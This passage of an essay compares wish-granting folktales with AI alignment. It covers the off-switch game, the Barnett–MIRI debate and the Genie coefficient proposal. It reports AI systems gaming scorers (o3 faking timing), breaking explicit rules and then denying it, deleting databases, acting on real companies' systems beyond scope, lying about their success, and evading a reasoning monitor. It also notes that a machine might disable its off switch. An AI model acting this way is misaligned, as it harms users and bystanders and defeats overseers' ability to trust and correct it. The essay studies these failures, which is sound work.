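Here E[*π*′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of what she knows, which shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The second is the value that would be lost if she overruled the machine at random.

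A machine is sometimes right to bypass the person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a machine with a wrong objective and a low estimate of people's judgment would bypass them by the same reasoning.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Adding more uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this "a fine balance".

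The machine also has to allow for people's mistakes when it learns what they want. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Russell also worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He lists both as open problems.

Unlike a typical wisher, the person in the game knows what the announced action is worth to her. The father would have refused the money if the paw had announced the accident at the factory, but he would have agreed if it had announced only that £200 was on its way. An off switch helps only if the person learns about the consequences that matter to her, and these may be ones that neither she nor the machine has mentioned.

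Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the machine in their game can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the off switch, gather the information it needed and then decide for itself.

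## Whether today's AI systems fail as the granter does

People who call an AI system a genie may have any of three failures in mind. In *misreading*, the system misunderstands the request, as Jupiter arguably does when he treats a curse as a wish. In *disregard*, it understands the request but does something else, as God does in the tale from the *Nights*. With a *substitute aim*, the system's makers gave it a goal other than fulfilling the request, on purpose or by accident. The monkey's paw may be an example, if its real purpose is to teach the holy man's lesson.

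A substitute aim can cause disregard, so the two failures can look alike from outside. A single conversation can reveal disregard, but to show a substitute aim, researchers have to find out what the system pursues across many requests or how training changed it. Wording a request more carefully helps only against misreading.

A harmless example of a substitute aim arose when OpenAI trained a model to have a "Nerdy" personality, using a program that scored how well outputs fitted that personality. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that outputs mentioning goblins and gremlins scored higher, and that several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them excessively.

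### Understanding a request and caring about it

The literal genie began to look like an outdated picture of AI once language models could follow ordinary English. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He thinks this should lead writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, to see AI alignment as easier than they did before.

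Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from having a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understood might lie or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave reasonable answers when people asked it, nearly as good as an average person's. He thinks MIRI expected such a function to be hard to produce, even apart from the difficulty of making an AI care about it, though he doesn't claim that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand people. As evidence that MIRI expected this difficulty, he cites a 2017 talk in which Soares called the flooding broom in Disney's *Fantasia* "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

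MIRI's reply is that an AI can know what people want without caring. Bensinger's slogan in a 2013 essay was that the genie knows but doesn't care. Barnett notes that this genie does care about its programmed objective, which it would maximize exactly, and is indifferent only to what the programmer meant. In a passage Barnett quotes, Bensinger says the programmers' imperfect grasp of human values still drives the AI long after it has become clever enough to understand those values fully. Telling the AI to adopt better values later doesn't help, because somebody has to write that instruction in code too.

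In his 2024 note, Yudkowsky complains that people misrepresent his essay on wishes as claiming that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He says he would have used an AI as his example if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He thinks the complexity of values matters because of what someone would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

The essay supports Yudkowsky on this, since the Outcome Pump can't misread anything. But the note doesn't address the argument made by Barnett, who also rejects the claim that Yudkowsky is denying. Barnett argues that if a safe wish has to contain most of a person's values, a model that supplies those values on demand does much of the drafting. Bensinger later admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected GPT-4's command of language so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's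 destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

A model that can judge outcomes resembles the agency Wiener wanted for judging translations, and it has the same weakness, because a system that aims for good verdicts has a reason to find outcomes that the judge wrongly approves. In a separate post, Barnett allows that GPT-4 may only understand morality without caring about being good, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes, as it would in a person. He adds that this doesn't show that smarter AIs will be easy to align.

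Some writers doubt that today's AI systems even understand what users want. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write of AI that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills". They cite an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages) that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. These outcomes don't show that the agents misunderstood their requests, since the gym agent could have cancelled the reservations knowing that the other members would object.

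### Systems that know they are cheating

One way to test whether a system has misread a request is to ask it about the request. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did this with OpenAI's model o3. METR gave o3 programming tasks that were scored automatically. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its code instead found the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the code seemed to run almost instantly. This is *specification gaming*, scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. It is usually called *reward hacking* when the objective is a training reward, but METR, like many others, also uses that name for cheating on tests.

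METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. It therefore probably didn't cheat because it misread the user's intention, though a model can reject a plan afterwards without having considered the user's intention when it acted. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what users wanted, so it still misread some requests.

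METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. According to the figures Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt, 16 with an instruction not to cheat, 14 with an instruction not to reward hack, and 19 with an instruction to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Twenty runs are too few to show that this last instruction made cheating more likely, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

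Unlike o3, a literal-minded granter would have obeyed the words "do not cheat." The argument from Wiener and Yudkowsky starts with a wisher who leaves out a condition, but METR stated the condition and o3 broke it anyway. o3 took the score literally, so its conduct counts as a literal grant only if the scoring program, rather than the instruction, was the real wish.

Cheating was rare in most of METR's tests. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and did so in every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the scoring code there, or because the tasks were harder. METR also paid people to get high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated in the way o3 did. But people had simpler ways to cheat,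 such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on five leading models doing cybersecurity exercises. The institute counted any step outside an exercise's scope or against an explicit rule as cheating, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it, and Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions. These are clear cases of disregard. Most of the five would not admit to cheating when asked, so a model's answers about its own conduct are less reliable evidence than o3's frankness might suggest.

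### Whether training gave them another aim

Many current models go through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour a program called the *grader* rewards. A model that aims for the grader's reward and a model that aims to help the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.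 The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any invented documents, the later version broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. It became honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in tests of coding style, where later versions increasingly followed what they believed the grader preferred. Their beliefs about what users or developers preferred did not gain influence in the same way.

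This is stronger evidence for a substitute aim than any model's description of itself. In one transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, a user asks for an odd number but the attached data shows a grader rewarding even ones. The model, which could hardly have misread "odd", follows the grader. But these versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

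If training can instil an unwanted aim, developers might prevent this by changing what they ask the model to do. Rogero describes experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which learning to reward hack also made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The researchers reduced this effect by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The instructions then matched what the training rewarded, so a model that cheated was still following them. This method doesn't always work, and researchers don't understand well why it works when it does.

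### Cheating rates and real incidents

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, while the Gemini 4 models were between 8.0% and 19.5%. The margins of error are wide, so small differences between the models with the lowest rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

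The rates show that developers can build agents that seldom cheat in these scenarios, but they don't show why other agents cheat. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one example, an agent clearing space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may not have noticed that the file was in use, or it may have noticed and deleted it anyway.

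In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. These incidents fit the four premises of the wish argument better than o3's cheating does. The requests left out an important condition, the models were capable enough to do damage, and they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human taking a turn.

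Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that description in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task.

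Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests careless misreading. Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it kept writing that it was in a simulation, and clearer evidence to the contrary made little difference to its actions until it was unambiguous. If a system believes whatever lets it continue, its failure lies somewhere between misreading and disregard.

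Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It could not find a single cause in their training, and biased reasoning did not become more common over the training runs it examined. But the incidents don't rule out a general drive to finish tasks whatever the consequences, which would also be a substitute aim.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but milder cheating does happen there. Rogero cites a study by the research organization Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. The study found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of the sessions.

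### The Genie coefficient

These studies count slightly different things. Raghavan and Schneier proposed a common measure in August 2026, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. The Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what an agent did and what a reasonable person would have taken the user's request to mean. The proposal sets out principles for designing tests but gives no formula.

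It describes two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes the request literally and produces something the user never intended, such as a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A golem genie gets the right result but does harm along the way, such as by breaking into an airline's system to book a flight. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations was a golem genie. An agent can be both at once, and either kind of result could come from misreading, disregard or a substitute aim.

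An agent that refused every request, stalled, or asked questions until the user gave up would get a perfect score, because it would never do anything unreasonable. Raghavan and Schneier therefore want tests to measure both genie behaviour and whether the job gets done. But they also say a competent person sometimes asks for clarification. The judges would therefore have to decide which questions were worth asking.

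They would also weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and score systems on their worst behaviour. Gray Swan's average counts a small cheat the same as a disastrous one. They recommend testing the same model inside different *harnesses*, the ordinary software that controls which tools a model can use and when, to show which restrictions prevent harm. If an agent violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they blame the agent and not the user, whereas most tellers of the folktale blame the wisher.

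*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), published in the same month, uses a design close to the one they recommend. It plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect cheating. It also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents kinds of cheating that the warning doesn't mention. Automatic detection is more reliable than a human or AI judge, but it only works for the planted shortcuts, so it misses many other things a reasonable person would object to.

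### Acting on a passing remark

The agents in these tests all had real requests to fulfil, whereas Perrault's woodcutter had not meant to make one. The nearest modern equivalent to his case is probably an agent that does more than anyone wanted. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. The largest category is "overeagerness", with 1,566 reports (43%), while reward hacking has 217 (6%). A language model assigned the labels and nobody verified the incidents, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such failures occur. They also don't distinguish an agent that goes beyond a real request from one that acts on a remark not meant as a request.

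Raghavan and Schneier give an example of an agent stretching a request. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot software and started a local web server, and it found the bug. This is more like the Hungarian sausage, which was long enough to fence in the garden, than the sausage on the nose. An agent would repeat Jupiter's mistake if it deleted a folder because a programmer had typed in frustration, "I wish this whole folder would disappear."

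Asking for confirmation would be a good remedy for that mistake, because the programmer knows at once that he didn't mean it. Giving people time to think is less useful, since the Estonian couple had three days and still lost a wish by making a remark about soup.

Asking for confirmation helps less against an agent that cheats or harms other people. Like the off switch, it works only if the user learns about the things he would object to. Most people would say yes to "Shall I book the class?", but fewer would agree if they were told that booking it meant cancelling a stranger's place. An agent that disregards what the user wants has little reason to mention the cancellation. A user who has already approved fifty routine steps may also approve the next one without reading it.

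Another approach is to have separate software block only the dangerous actions. Anthropic found that the blocking system in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. But another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated too.
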